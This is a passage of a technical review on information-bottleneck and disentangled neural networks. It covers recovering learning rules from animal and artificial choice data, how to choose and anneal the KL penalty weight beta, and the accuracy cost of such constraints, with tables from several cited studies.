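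The other bandit-playing program, an actor-critic, keeps a single running average of reward across both sides, called its value. It also has a policy, a number measuring how strongly it prefers left over right. A reward changes the policy more when the value is low, because the reward is then more surprising. The value depends only on reward, while the policy depends on choice, reward and value.

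Again, two latents carried information. One received only the reward and tracked the program's value variable. The other received the choice, the reward and the first latent, and tracked the policy. In the second latent's plots, the line moved up or down with the first latent, which shows the dependence on value. The latents therefore matched the program's variables and also which variables depend on which, a result that would be hard to get by chance.

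The original actor-critic, though, has separate policy numbers for left and right. One is always the negative of the other, so Miller and colleagues combined them into a single variable before the comparison. A learner would make the same choices whether it stored one number or two, so no network could distinguish the two cases from behaviour.

A third program received clicks on the left and right and kept a running difference between the counts. Once the difference reached a limit, it stayed there for the rest of the trial. After training on 200,000 trials, the network had one open latent, which tracked the running difference and also stopped at the limit.

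### Failures and comparisons

These successes depend on β. Miller and colleagues trained three copies of the network on each program's data at each of nine values of β between 0.00001 and 0.1. At the highest values, too few bottlenecks opened and the predictions got worse. At the lowest values, too many opened but the predictions were typically still good, so a network can predict the choices well and still have the wrong structure.

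Networks with intermediate values had about the right number of open bottlenecks. According to Miller and colleagues, every network with exactly the right number also had the right structure and similar update rules. This is encouraging, but they checked by looking at plots and did not publish the plots from the repeated runs. The figures look convincing, though Miller and colleagues call the matches "strikingly similar" without measuring the similarity. A measurement would have shown how close the networks were to one another, or how much worse a failed run was.

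The researchers also trained ordinary recurrent networks with two units and no bottlenecks. On the Q-learning data, these often separated the two action values too, so that test provides little evidence about the benefit of the penalty. The actor-critic and click-counter data are more informative, because there each unit's update depended on the other unit and on both inputs, and the plots looked nothing like the true rules. The ordinary networks lacked both the penalty and the separate update networks, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

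The network's design also fits these artificial learners unusually well. If w is 0.3 and u is the reward, the formula in step 3 above is exactly the Q-learning update for the chosen side and also the update for the actor-critic's value. An animal's memory may not change by weighted averages at all, so a fairer test would use artificial learners whose rules the formula fits badly, or that have more variables than the network has latents.

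### From artificial learners to animals and people

*Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs* (Jain, Daw and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to brain signals. Dopamine responses often resemble a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Jain and colleagues first trained the network on a Q-learning program's choices. They then froze it and trained a separate network to predict the program's reward prediction error from the latents and the current choice and reward.

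Two latents opened in the first stage, and the second network used the same two. This is a useful check on what the latents contain, because choices depend only on the difference between the two action values, while the prediction error depends on the value of the chosen side. The latents therefore have to hold more than the difference. It is less surprising that both networks used the same latents, since the second network had no other record of past trials and latents that close in the first stage tend to hold almost nothing.

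On recordings from mice, where nobody knows the true variables, Jain and colleagues found the same overlap between the latents used for choices and for dopamine. The network's normalised likelihood, roughly the probability it gave to the choice the mouse made, was 0.602. A hand-written learning model scored 0.617, and guessing scores 0.5. For dopamine, the network's squared error was 1.655, slightly lower than the 1.672 of the same hand-written model fitted to dopamine alone. The paper gives no margins of error, so these small differences may not mean much.

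Liu, Miller and Seo (2024), in *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, used the design to model monkeys playing matching pennies against a computer that exploited any predictable pattern. For one monkey, the network had four latents. The researchers interpreted two as slow records of the sides that the monkey and its opponent had favoured. A third tracked the monkey's own recent choices, and the fourth seemed to push it to switch sides after repeating a choice, especially when it had just missed a reward. These interpretations are plausible, and the model fitted better than a standard learning model. But they come from inspecting one animal's plots, and the researchers planned to test them by perturbing the latents.

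In the 2025 study *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization*, 41 participants learned a task with hidden structure at several timescales while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers first trained the network on artificial data from a hand-written model fitted to human behaviour, then continued training on the participants' own choices. The network reproduced how people applied what they had learned to new versions of the task, and a small set of latents corresponded to the task's abstract structure. Some of that agreement may come from the hand-written model, since the network had learned to imitate it before training on any human choices. Training a second network without that first stage would help show how much.

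Miller and colleagues call a recovered model a hypothesis that is not guaranteed to match the mechanism in the brain, because behaviour gives only a limited view of that mechanism. In their fits to rats, for example, the same rat's choices produced one, two or three open latents depending on β. They propose testing a model by setting one latent to zero on certain trials, recording how the network's choices change, and then checking whether silencing the corresponding brain activity changes the animal's choices in the same way.

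## How is the penalty weight chosen?

Researchers usually choose the penalty weight, β, by training networks at many values and comparing how well they predict and how readable their latents are. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a network often predicts best when the penalty is too weak to separate its latents. Some researchers change β during training, or set a target for the information in the latents or for the error and adjust β by a simple rule to meet it.

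### Why accuracy alone is not enough

A researcher chooses the penalty weight, β, through a meta-parameter search, training many networks with different settings and picking one. Most searches give each network a single score and keep the network with the best one, but the usual scores don't work well here.

Training error is the worst of these measures for choosing β. In the earlier two-output example, each open latent left an average error of ½β, so the error kept falling as β approached zero. The same happens in general, because the penalty can only restrict how closely a network fits its training data. Choosing β to minimize training error therefore leads to β = 0. Minimizing the total loss does too, because a smaller β reduces the KL penalty's contribution for any given network.

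Error on held-out examples, which the network never sees in training, is a better score. A moderate penalty can reduce overfitting, so the best β may well be above zero. But held-out error doesn't measure whether a person can read the latents. Two mixed latents can predict as well as two separate ones, and surplus open latents often do little harm. (Miller and colleagues' networks still predicted well at the lowest values of β, although too many of their bottlenecks were open.)

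In *Attention-enhanced variational learning for physically informed discovery*, Bajpai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used held-out loss to choose the number of latents. Their network predicts the hardness of metallic glasses, which are alloys whose atoms have no regular crystal arrangement. They ran a Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. After 50 trials, the best network had 16 latents. Only five of these had a large effect on the predicted hardness, and a single direction in the latent space tracked hardness closely (R² above 0.95). The extra latents may have helped the network reconstruct each alloy's composition, which it also had to do.

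Sixteen latents suited Bajpai and colleagues' main purpose, designing new alloys. They made five alloys, all among the hardest metallic glasses on record. But sixteen latents are a lot for a person to name, and the researchers left open what each one means physically.

A search for a readable network therefore needs a second score. This can be the number of open latents, the mutual information between them, or the agreement between runs, none of which requires knowing the true factors.

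### Why a published β does not carry over

Guo and colleagues finished training at β = 10⁻⁷. Miles, Carbone and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression*, used about 0.5, five million times as large. The effect of β depends on how researchers write the loss, so their penalty was not necessarily stronger by the same factor.

Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change which network minimises it. Miles and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten latents on simulated spectra of an impurity in a metal, each with 333 points. In their formula, the error is the sum of the squared errors over all points. The other rows show what β would have to be for the same training under different conventions:

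| How the loss is written | Equivalent β |
|---|---|
| Squared errors summed over points, KL penalty summed over latents | 0.5 |
| The same, with half the squared error | 0.25 |
| Squared errors averaged over points | 0.0015 |
| KL penalty averaged over latents | 5 |
| Squared errors summed, with every spectrum multiplied by 10 | 50 |

Bajpai and colleagues average the KL penalty over their 16 latents, so their final β of 0.0007 is equivalent to about 0.00004 when the penalty is summed. Readers can't interpret a reported β without knowing which parts of the loss the paper sums and which it averages.

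Miles and colleagues advise raising β in proportion to the size of the input, because a summed error grows with the number of outputs. They also advise lowering it in proportion to the number of latents, but this is only a rough guide, since closed latents add almost nothing to the penalty. Hartmann, Goetzke and colleagues (2022) write in *Unsupervised real-world knowledge extraction via disentangled variational autoencoders for photon diagnostics* that the best β also depends strongly on the noise in the data and on the size and shape of the region that matters.

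Researchers who know the noise level in their data can use it to choose a starting value for the penalty weight, β. If the loss uses summed squared errors, β equals twice the variance that a standard variational autoencoder would assume for the error at each point. If an instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, β could therefore start near 0.0002. The study of spectra used a β of 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of 0.5 on data that run from 0 to 1. That is almost certainly far too large to be a realistic error estimate, which suggests the researchers wanted simplicity and accepted a worse reconstruction.

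The penalty in nats and the error relative to that of an unpenalised network are easier to transfer between studies because they don't depend on how the researcher wrote the loss.

### A search step by step

A search can proceed as follows:

1. Decide how to scale the outputs and write down the exact loss.
2. Give the network more latents than it is likely to need, and train it at β = 0 for comparison.
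3. Choose a logarithmic grid, in which each β is a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Latents for strong and weak factors can close at values of β that differ by a factor of thousands, so equal steps would miss most of the changes.
4. Train several networks at each β, with different random seeds.
5. Plot held-out error against the KL penalty, with one point for each network.
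6. Count the open latents in every network and measure the mutual information between them.
7. Apply a selection rule written down before the search.

The plot in step 5 shows how much each additional nat of penalty reduces the error. When training has found the best solution, the slope of the curve at each point equals −β. At β = 0.01, for instance, one more nat would reduce the error by only 0.01. Many curves fall steeply up to a corner, beyond which more information barely reduces the error.

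The numbers below are invented. Suppose a network with six latents predicts a house's heating use for each month, and a researcher trains it five times at each value of β.

| β | Average held-out error | Average KL penalty (nats) | Open latents in the five runs | Highest mutual information between two latents (nats, average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.400 | 14.2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.31 |
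| 0.001 | 0.403 | 9.6 | 5, 4, 5, 6, 4 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.420 | 6.1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 3.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.800 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | – |

The researcher first keeps every β whose average error is at most 10% above the lowest. Of those, the researcher keeps only values at which at least four of the five runs have the same number of open latents and no two latents share more than 0.01 nats of information on average. If several values remain, the researcher chooses the largest.

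The error limit is 0.44, which excludes β = 0.1 and β = 1. At β = 0.0001, every run has six open latents, but some of these overlap heavily. At β = 0.001, the number of open latents varies between runs. The rule therefore selects β = 0.01 and three latents. To choose among the four networks with three open latents, the researcher can compare their total losses on held-out data. These losses are comparable because all four networks have the same β.

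The rate at which the error rises as the penalty falls is a check on the training. Between β = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty falls by 2.6 nats and the error rises by 0.13, or 0.05 per nat. This lies between the two values of β, as it should. A rate well outside that range would suggest that some networks had stopped training too early or got stuck.

The next step would be to test a finer grid of β values between 0.001 and 0.1. If three latents stay open over a wide range of β, that number is more convincing than if it appears at only one value. Someone interested only in the two main influences on heating could also defend β = 0.1, but their rule for choosing β should allow for the larger error from the start. Otherwise, it is tempting to pick the network whose latents happen to look familiar.

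The held-out error for the chosen penalty weight is slightly too optimistic, because the researcher chose that weight partly for its low error. A third set of examples, used only once, gives a fairer estimate. Hartmann and colleagues had enough data to do this easily, with 33 million examples for training, 1 million for validation and 6 million for testing.

### Choosing a setting past the corner

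Miles and colleagues ran a similar search, with three networks at each β, and found a clear corner in the plot of error against penalty. Rescaling the data can move the apparent corner on linear axes, so they also plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales. On that plot, the corner becomes an inflection point, and rescaling shifts the curve without changing its shape.

Three physical parameters determined the spectra in the smaller dataset, and five determined those in the larger one. As β increased near the corner, the number of open latents fell from four to three to two on the smaller dataset and from six to five to four on the larger one. These counts roughly matched the number of parameters, but the latents did not correspond one-to-one with the parameters.

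The researchers then chose a stronger penalty, about 0.5, to force the network to combine the parameters into a few high-level quantities. At this value, only two latents stayed open on the smaller dataset. For the larger dataset, they show a network with β = 0.3 and three open latents. The approach worked well on the smaller dataset, where one latent had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the Kondo temperature, the energy scale that sets the width of the spectrum's central peak. An automated search for formulas then recovered the main part of the known expression for this temperature.

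The stronger penalty also removed real detail, as the chosen networks tended to miss small peaks at the sides of the spectra. At β = 0.002, a network trained on the larger dataset reproduced those peaks, but six latents had a substantial effect on the output, and the researchers could only partly interpret them. At β of about 0.00006, all ten latents affected the output, and several had similar effects.

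Choosing a point past the corner is reasonable for someone who wants the most important factors, but then the number of open latents doesn't show how many factors there are. At each β, Miles and colleagues plotted the network with the fewest open latents out of three, so someone who trained only one network might well find more open latents. To pick the final networks, they also considered which had the "simplest structure" in latent space, which another researcher could judge differently.

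A larger search doesn't guarantee that each property ends up in a single latent. Hartmann and colleagues trained about 700 networks to tune their settings and chose a penalty weight of β = 0.034. Four detectors recorded each pulse from a free-electron laser as 14,000 numbers in total, and an autoencoder compressed these into 12 latents. The position of the main peak, which gives the energy of the light, still took up two latents that varied roughly like a sine and a cosine. The researchers had to train another small network to turn the pair into one accurate value.

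They identified the latents by comparing them with measurements from conventional analysis, which was reliable for only about 3% of the test data. A small labelled set like this could also be used to compute the second score in a search, such as how well each known property matches a single latent.

### Choosing the number of latents

The penalty can switch off surplus latents, but many researchers also try different numbers of latents. Hartmann and colleagues started with one and added more until the loss stopped improving noticeably, at 12. Some of the 12 encoded equipment faults, including a zigzag caused by recording chips that amplified the signal unequally. The network had to reconstruct the whole recording, so it encoded these faults as well as the properties of the light.

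"Stopped improving" is a vague criterion when results vary between runs. *Achieving Occam's razor* (Antal, Chesebro and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise one. Its method, FixFit, finds how many independent quantities a scientific model's output depends on. A network with a narrow layer and no KL penalty predicts that output from the scientific model's parameters. The researchers train ten networks at each width of this layer and choose the smallest width whose error does not differ significantly from the lowest average error.

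| Scientific model | Original parameters | Latents chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One body orbiting another | 4 | 2 |
| Regulation of blood glucose | 6 | 4 |
| Activity across brain regions | 11 | 4 |

Two is the correct number for the orbit, because two numbers describe the size and shape of an ellipse. A separate program that analyses the blood glucose equations also found that four parameters could be determined from the output. Nobody knew the correct number for the brain model in advance, so that result is harder to check.

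The result of this rule depends on the number of runs. With only three networks at each width, a real improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the rule would give too few latents. With hundreds, the rule might add a latent for an improvement too small to matter. A researcher can avoid this by also setting a minimum improvement that justifies an extra latent.

Antal and colleagues note that the latents FixFit finds are not unique, which is expected without noise or a penalty. The width search can still be a useful first step before a search over β. When Miles and colleagues set β to 0, the error rose rapidly below about three latents for the smaller dataset and below about five for the larger one. These numbers agree with the counts they found at the corner, which is reassuring because the two methods are different.

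### Changing β during training

Annealing means changing β on a schedule during training. Miles and colleagues started β at 0 and raised it smoothly to its final value. By their formula, β reached half of that value after about 275 of the 2,000 passes through the data, and 96% after 1,000. The slow start helps prevent posterior collapse. The shape of the increase made little difference as long as it was slow enough.

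Guo and colleagues did the opposite. With a small constant β their latents overlapped, and with a large one the predictions were too inaccurate. They therefore began with a large β to separate the latents and then lowered it to let the predictions improve. Their schedule is an S-shaped curve:

β(t) = β₁ + (β₂ − β₁) / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is the number of passes through the data, β₁ and β₂ are the values at the two ends of the curve, t₀ is its midpoint and r sets how quickly it falls. They needed three versions of the curve:

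| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.485 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β₂ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| r | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| t₀ | 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Passes kept in the final network | 0 to 5,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 6,000 to 12,250 |
| β over those passes (calculated) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

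The first schedule eventually gave accurate predictions, but by then the latents were no longer independent enough. Guo and colleagues went back to the network as it was after 5,000 passes, when the latents were still almost independent, and decreased β more slowly from there. They repeated this at 6,000 passes. The first schedule would have lowered β from 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ in about 2,250 passes, whereas the third took about 6,000. They describe the slower decrease as crucial for keeping the latents separate.

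They finished training with β fixed at 10⁻⁷ while increasing the batch size and reducing the learning rate, which improved accuracy further without mixing the latents. Among schedules with accuracy close to that of a network trained at β = 0, they looked for the one with the lowest mutual information between latents.

Starting with a low penalty weight protects latents from collapsing before the decoder has learned to use them, while starting with a high one makes the network separate the strongest factors before it adds weaker ones. Both approaches still require a search. Guo and colleagues replaced the single weight β with four numbers for each stage and found suitable values by experiment.

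### Setting a target and letting β follow

Instead of choosing β, a researcher can choose how much information the layer should carry. Burgess and colleagues did this when they gradually raised the permitted KL penalty on dSprites. They used the loss

loss = prediction error + γ × |KL penalty − C|

where C is the target capacity in nats and γ is a large fixed number that keeps the penalty close to C. A target in nats is easier to understand than a value of β. But the absolute value also penalises a network for using less than C, so too high a target can push irrelevant detail into the latents. The network might even reach the target without carrying more information, by making the latents' overall distribution less like the standard Gaussian.

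Bajpai and colleagues also set a target, an average KL penalty of 0.15 nats per latent, but reached it by adjusting β. After each pass through the data, their program multiplied β by 1.05 if the penalty was above the target and divided it by 1.05 otherwise. At that rate, a tenfold change takes about 47 passes. β changed quickly at first and then settled at 0.0007.

With 16 latents, the target adds up to 2.4 nats, about enough to distinguish 11 equally likely cases. The network could meet this target by spreading the information across all 16 latents, or by putting it all in one and keeping the rest closed. So although the controller made training more stable, it did not ensure that the arrangement was readable.

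A target for the error may suit scientific work better, because researchers often know how accurate a prediction needs to be. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, proposed a method called GECO that makes the KL penalty as small as possible while keeping the error within a chosen tolerance. Its loss is

loss = KL penalty + λ × (prediction error − tolerance)

The program raises λ when a running average of the error is above the tolerance and lowers it when the average is below. This is equivalent to adjusting β, because dividing the loss by λ gives a penalty weight of β = 1/λ. If sky surveys require predictions accurate to 1%, a cosmologist could base the tolerance on that figure and let the program find the strongest penalty that meets it.

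If no network can reach the tolerance, λ keeps growing and β shrinks towards zero, so it is sensible to train an unpenalised network first to see what accuracy is possible. Meeting the tolerance does not guarantee that the latents are separate, so the researcher still has to check them afterwards.

### When a range of β skips the middle

Searching over β assumes that different values give different compromises between information and error. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that this assumption can fail when the input completely determines the target, as it does in many classification tasks, where each image has exactly one correct label.

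Take ten equally common digits. A network that knows nothing about the image has an average prediction error of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Every nat of information about the digit lowers the error by exactly one nat, until the error reaches zero. If I is the amount of information the latents carry, and all of it concerns the digit, the loss is

2.30 − I + βI

The best solution carries all 2.30 nats if β is below 1, because each nat then reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and carries none if β is above 1. At β = 1, every amount between 0 and 2.30 nats gives the same loss. Therefore, no value of β reliably produces a network that carries 1 nat.

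Kolchinsky and colleagues address this by squaring the information term. The loss becomes 2.30 − I + βI², which is lowest at I = 1/(2β) as long as that value is at most 2.30. The best network carries 1 nat at β = 0.5 and 2 nats at β = 0.25. Each additional nat adds more to the penalty than the one before, so different values of β give different points on the curve.

This result applies to ideal solutions and the exact mutual information. Real networks minimise an upper bound and may not find the best solution, so the jump can occur somewhere else or be less abrupt. In Alemi and colleagues' network, for example, the error rose sharply at a β of about 0.01 instead of 1. The problem also depends on how the loss measures error. In the two-output example, the inputs also determined the outputs exactly, but the loss used squared error, and each additional nat reduced it by less than the last. A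 search over β could therefore reach every level of compression. Most networks that predict physical quantities use squared error, so they are less likely than classifiers to have this problem.

Reaching the middle of the curve doesn't guarantee an interesting code either. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that a network could pass on the correct label for a random half of the images and nothing for the rest. This code carries half of the information optimally, but it wouldn't show a person which digits resemble each other.

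### Ranking networks by agreement between runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, by Duan and colleagues, describes a method that can rank both values of β and individual networks by comparing latents across runs. The researcher trains several networks at each β and gives them all the same inputs. For every pair of networks with the same settings, a program computes how strongly each open latent in one is related to each open latent in the other. A pair scores highly if every open latent has one strong match and no others. Each network's score is the median over its pairs, so one low-scoring pair has little effect on it.

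Low agreement can reveal that runs with the same error and the same number of open latents contain different mixtures of the factors.

The researcher should first set a limit on the prediction error, then rank by agreement only the networks that meet it. Agreement alone isn't enough, because networks with a single open latent have no other latent to mix it with, so they may agree almost perfectly while predicting badly.

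## How much prediction accuracy does the layer cost?

The loss of accuracy can be close to zero or very large, depending on the strength of the penalty, the amount of data and the task. Lightly penalised networks predicted rats' choices as well as ordinary ones did, while image classifiers that had to work from 512 penalised latents lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy. None of these studies tested whether people understood the constrained networks better, so it is harder to say what researchers gain from the constraint.

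### Why a constraint can help on new data

A constraint can never improve the best possible fit to the training data. For example, networks of a given size with a KL penalty of at most 5 nats are a subset of all networks of that size, so the best fit among them can't be better than the best fit among all of them.

On new data, the constrained network can still do better, because a closer fit to the training data may include accidental patterns. Researchers disagree about which effect usually wins. Many papers describe a loss of accuracy as the price of interpretability, while others report readable models that predict as well as opaque ones. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show how both can be right. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort the possible models into readable and unreadable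 ones, and then split the error on new data into two parts:

error on new data = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set. Estimation error is the additional error that arises because training on limited data may produce a worse model from the set. Allowing only readable models can raise approximation error but never lower it. It often lowers estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck.

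An example shows when each part matters. Suppose a factor x follows a standard Gaussian, and the target is 0.03x plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model that ignores x has an extra squared error of 0.03², or 0.0009. A model that includes x has to estimate its effect from n training examples, and the error in that estimate adds roughly 1/n to the squared error.

| Training examples | Extra error from estimating the effect | Extra error from ignoring it | Better choice |
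|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | Ignore x |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Almost equal |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | Include x |

If the effect were 0.3 instead of 0.03, x would be worth including once there were about 11 examples. A KL penalty that shuts off the latent for a weak factor therefore helps when data are scarce but hurts when they are plentiful.

Dziugaite and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for classifiers that answer yes or no. For the worst model in the permitted set, the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to

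√(capacity / number of examples)

The capacity is the largest number of examples that the models in the set can label in every possible way. When the examples far outnumber the capacity, the gap is already small, so a constraint can't reduce it much, and any increase in approximation error lowers accuracy. The formula bounds only the worst case, so a particular constrained network can still overfit more than an unconstrained one.

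Readable models can also be harder to find. For example, a lender might approve a loan if an applicant meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always learn an accurate rule in this form. An efficient method exists if the rule can instead be written as one much longer list, which is harder to read. Both forms can make exactly the same decisions, so the difference in how hard they are to learn comes from the search. Similarly, a bottleneck network may predict badly because its latents collapsed during training, even though a better network with the same penalty exists.

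The detailed analysis covers only yes-or-no classification, and it requires that the judgement of what is readable be independent of the training data. Researchers who inspect the latents before choosing β violate this condition. But the argument about the best fit to the training data holds for any kind of prediction.

### Twenty rats choosing left or right

Miller and colleagues measured the drop in prediction accuracy most clearly. They fitted their disentangled recurrent network, which penalises both its latents and the inputs to their update rules, to the choices of 20 rats playing the two-armed bandit. They trained networks on each rat's even-numbered sessions and tested them on the odd-numbered ones, then did the reverse.

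They scored the predictions by normalised likelihood, as in the mouse study:

normalised likelihood = e^(log-likelihood / number of trials)

Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure too, but small differences in score compound over many trials. A model that scores 0.605 instead of 0.600 gives a sequence of 500 choices about 60 times the probability, although the prediction for any one trial hardly changes.

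The researchers compared the networks with two other models. The first was the best human-made model of these rats, which came from an intensive effort on the same data. It combines a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats past choices and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck is due to change. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, without a KL penalty. To avoid favouring the LSTM, the researchers chose its size and training time on half of the rats and tested it on the other half.

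At β = 0.003, the disentangled networks predicted about as well as the human-made model. At β = 0.001, they predicted slightly better than that model and about as well as the LSTMs. Miller and colleagues don't claim such a match at the two stronger penalties they tried, 0.01 and 0.03.

So a readable design can lose almost no accuracy on this task. But the LSTMs were also constrained, since choosing a suitable size and stopping training early both limit overfitting. The experiment therefore compares two ways of restraining a network. The result may also depend on the data. On the mouse recordings described earlier, a network of the same design predicted choices slightly less accurately than a hand-written model.

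Miller and colleagues also tested width on its own, using ordinary recurrent networks without a penalty. On the bandit data, one-unit networks scored 2.16 percentage points lower than two-unit networks, and networks with 3 to 14 units scored only 0.26 to 0.53 points higher than two-unit networks. In a second task, 19 rats heard clicks from both sides and had to choose the side with more. On that data, one-unit networks scored 0.36 points lower than two-unit networks, and larger networks scored at most 0.13 points higher. Two units were therefore enough for most of the achievable accuracy, though an unpenalised unit can carry far more information than a noisy latent.

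### What the simplest network leaves out

For one example rat in the bandit task, Miller and colleagues show what the network learned at three values of β:

| β | Open latents | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | A single latent mixes seeking rewards with repeating past choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | A slower latent that only tracks past choices joins the fast, reward-seeking one |
| 0.003 | 3 | A much slower latent responds to rewards and to the choice-tracking latent, and changes how the other two update |

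Someone who studied only the simplest network would conclude that the rat had a single memory that blended reward and habit. They might then search the brain for one signal instead of two that change at different speeds. They would also miss any sign that the rat's way of learning changes slowly over time.

However, the network with three latents is not clearly the best one to interpret. In the human-made model, the slow component affects choices directly, whereas in this network it alters the update rules of the other latents. Miller and colleagues are unsure whether this pattern matches any existing model of behaviour. The pattern might be a discovery or a complicated way of fitting something simpler.

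The click task gives a clearer example of a useful extra latent. One network had a single latent that added up the evidence from the clicks and drifted back towards zero in silence. Another network had a second latent as well, which dropped after every click and then recovered. While it was low, further clicks counted for less. This resembles sensory adaptation, which researchers often include when they write such models by hand. A stronger penalty could have removed this second latent.

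Miller and colleagues' rat networks were more accurate than the best human-made model only at β = 0.001, and all three networks shown for the example rat had larger values. The researchers nonetheless describe their rat models as both simple and more accurate than the human-made one. They also trained the networks they inspected on all of each rat's sessions, which left no unseen sessions for testing those networks. Their claim would be more convincing if they reported the accuracy and the latents of the same network.

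### Handwritten digits in 2016

The early results of Alemi and colleagues show both effects of a constraint. Their network with 256 latents misclassified the following share of test images at β = 0.001, compared with networks that used other methods against overfitting:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No special method | 1.38% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | 1.34% |
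| Label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain | 1.40% (1.23% in an earlier study) |
| Confidence penalty, which discourages overconfident predictions | 1.36% (1.17% in the earlier study) |
| Noisy layer with KL penalty | 1.13% |

The standard test set has 10,000 images, so the network with the layer classifies about 25 more correctly than the plain network, and about four more than the best earlier result. Alemi and colleagues acknowledged that these results were not state of the art even at the time.

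The error depended on β roughly as expected from the general argument. When β was very small, the test error was higher than the training error, a sign of overfitting. As more information passed through the layer, the latents became more informative about the training labels but not necessarily about the test labels. The best results came between β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, just below the sharp rise in error described earlier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network classified 80.12% correctly at β = 0.01 and 78.87% at β = 0.

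The gap between training and test results was even larger in the less accurate version with two latents. Using fewer latents did not reduce overfitting here, which is consistent with the theory because it limits only the worst case. Alemi and colleagues plotted where the network placed 1,000 test images, using β values of 0.001, 0.1 and 1 according to the review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). As β rose, the noise grew relative to the distance between images and the digits began to overlap. Predictions were still good at 0.1, ten times the value at which the 256-latent network's error rose sharply, but beyond a critical value of β the latents lost almost all information about the digit.

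This network's two latents are easy to plot, but the network was not designed to give each one its own meaning. Alemi and colleagues allowed the noise in the two latents to be correlated, which removes the main reason for them to learn separate factors.

### Adding a penalty to human-chosen concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts human-chosen concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict its final answer. A person can correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes. These models often predict less accurately than ordinary networks, and they can suffer from leakage, in which a concept's activation carries information beyond the concept itself. For example, the activation for "red wing" could be 0.93 with a forest in the background and 0.91 with water, and the final stage could learn to use that difference.

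In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce leakage by penalising the information that the concepts carry about the image. They tested two forms of the penalty on up to seven versions of the model, using three datasets. The accuracies below are for a common version with graded rather than yes-or-no concepts, where the whole network trains together. The last column covers all versions and both forms of the penalty.

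| Dataset | Network without concepts | Concept model | Concept model with penalty (two forms) | Results in all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 72.7%, 72.6% | 14 higher |
| Animals (AwA2) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 87.8%, 87.4% | 6 higher, 7 lower, 1 equal |
| Objects (aPY) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 85.0%, 86.0% | 8 higher, 2 lower |

Models with the penalty did consistently better on the birds but not on the animals, contrary to the paper's abstract. On the birds, even the penalised model was about 19 points less accurate than the network without concepts, partly because training was short. When Galliamov and colleagues trained ten times as long, the plain concept model reached 79.5% and the penalised ones 80.6% and 81.0%. The longer training improved accuracy by almost nine points, and the penalty by less than two.

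It is also unclear how the penalty improved accuracy. On the birds, accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers called this comparison inconclusive. Adding the penalty also required a noisy layer that the original models lacked. The researchers did not test that layer at β = 0, so the noise could be responsible for some of the gain. Mutual information measurements complicate the explanation further, because in some cases the original models compressed the image more than the penalised ones did. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the original models discard useful information along with irrelevant details.

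They also prove that a small enough penalty weight β tightens an upper limit on the error for new data. With 5,000 training images, for example, the proof requires β to be below about 0.002, but they used 0.5 in their main experiments. The proof therefore doesn't explain the improvements they measured.

The penalty lowered the leakage scores. On the bird data, one score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 for the version in the table. For another version, it fell only from 3.77 to about 3.6, which is within the variation between runs. The bird models had 112 concepts, so the experiments test an information penalty but not a layer with only a few latents.

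### Compressing pictures into 512 latents

In the study of variational feature compression mentioned earlier, Guo and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy. Their encoder turns a photograph into 512 latents, and the decoder turns these into a new picture for an existing classifier to label. To protect privacy, the new picture was meant to work for one chosen classifier and be useless to others, and the other classifiers' accuracy fell below 2%.

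The chosen classifiers also became less accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories:

| Classifier | Original pictures | New pictures | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.62% | 67.90% | 8.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 83.61% | 68.57% | 15.0 |
| ResNet152 | 85.46% | 70.12% | 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.34% | 72.23% | 16.1 |

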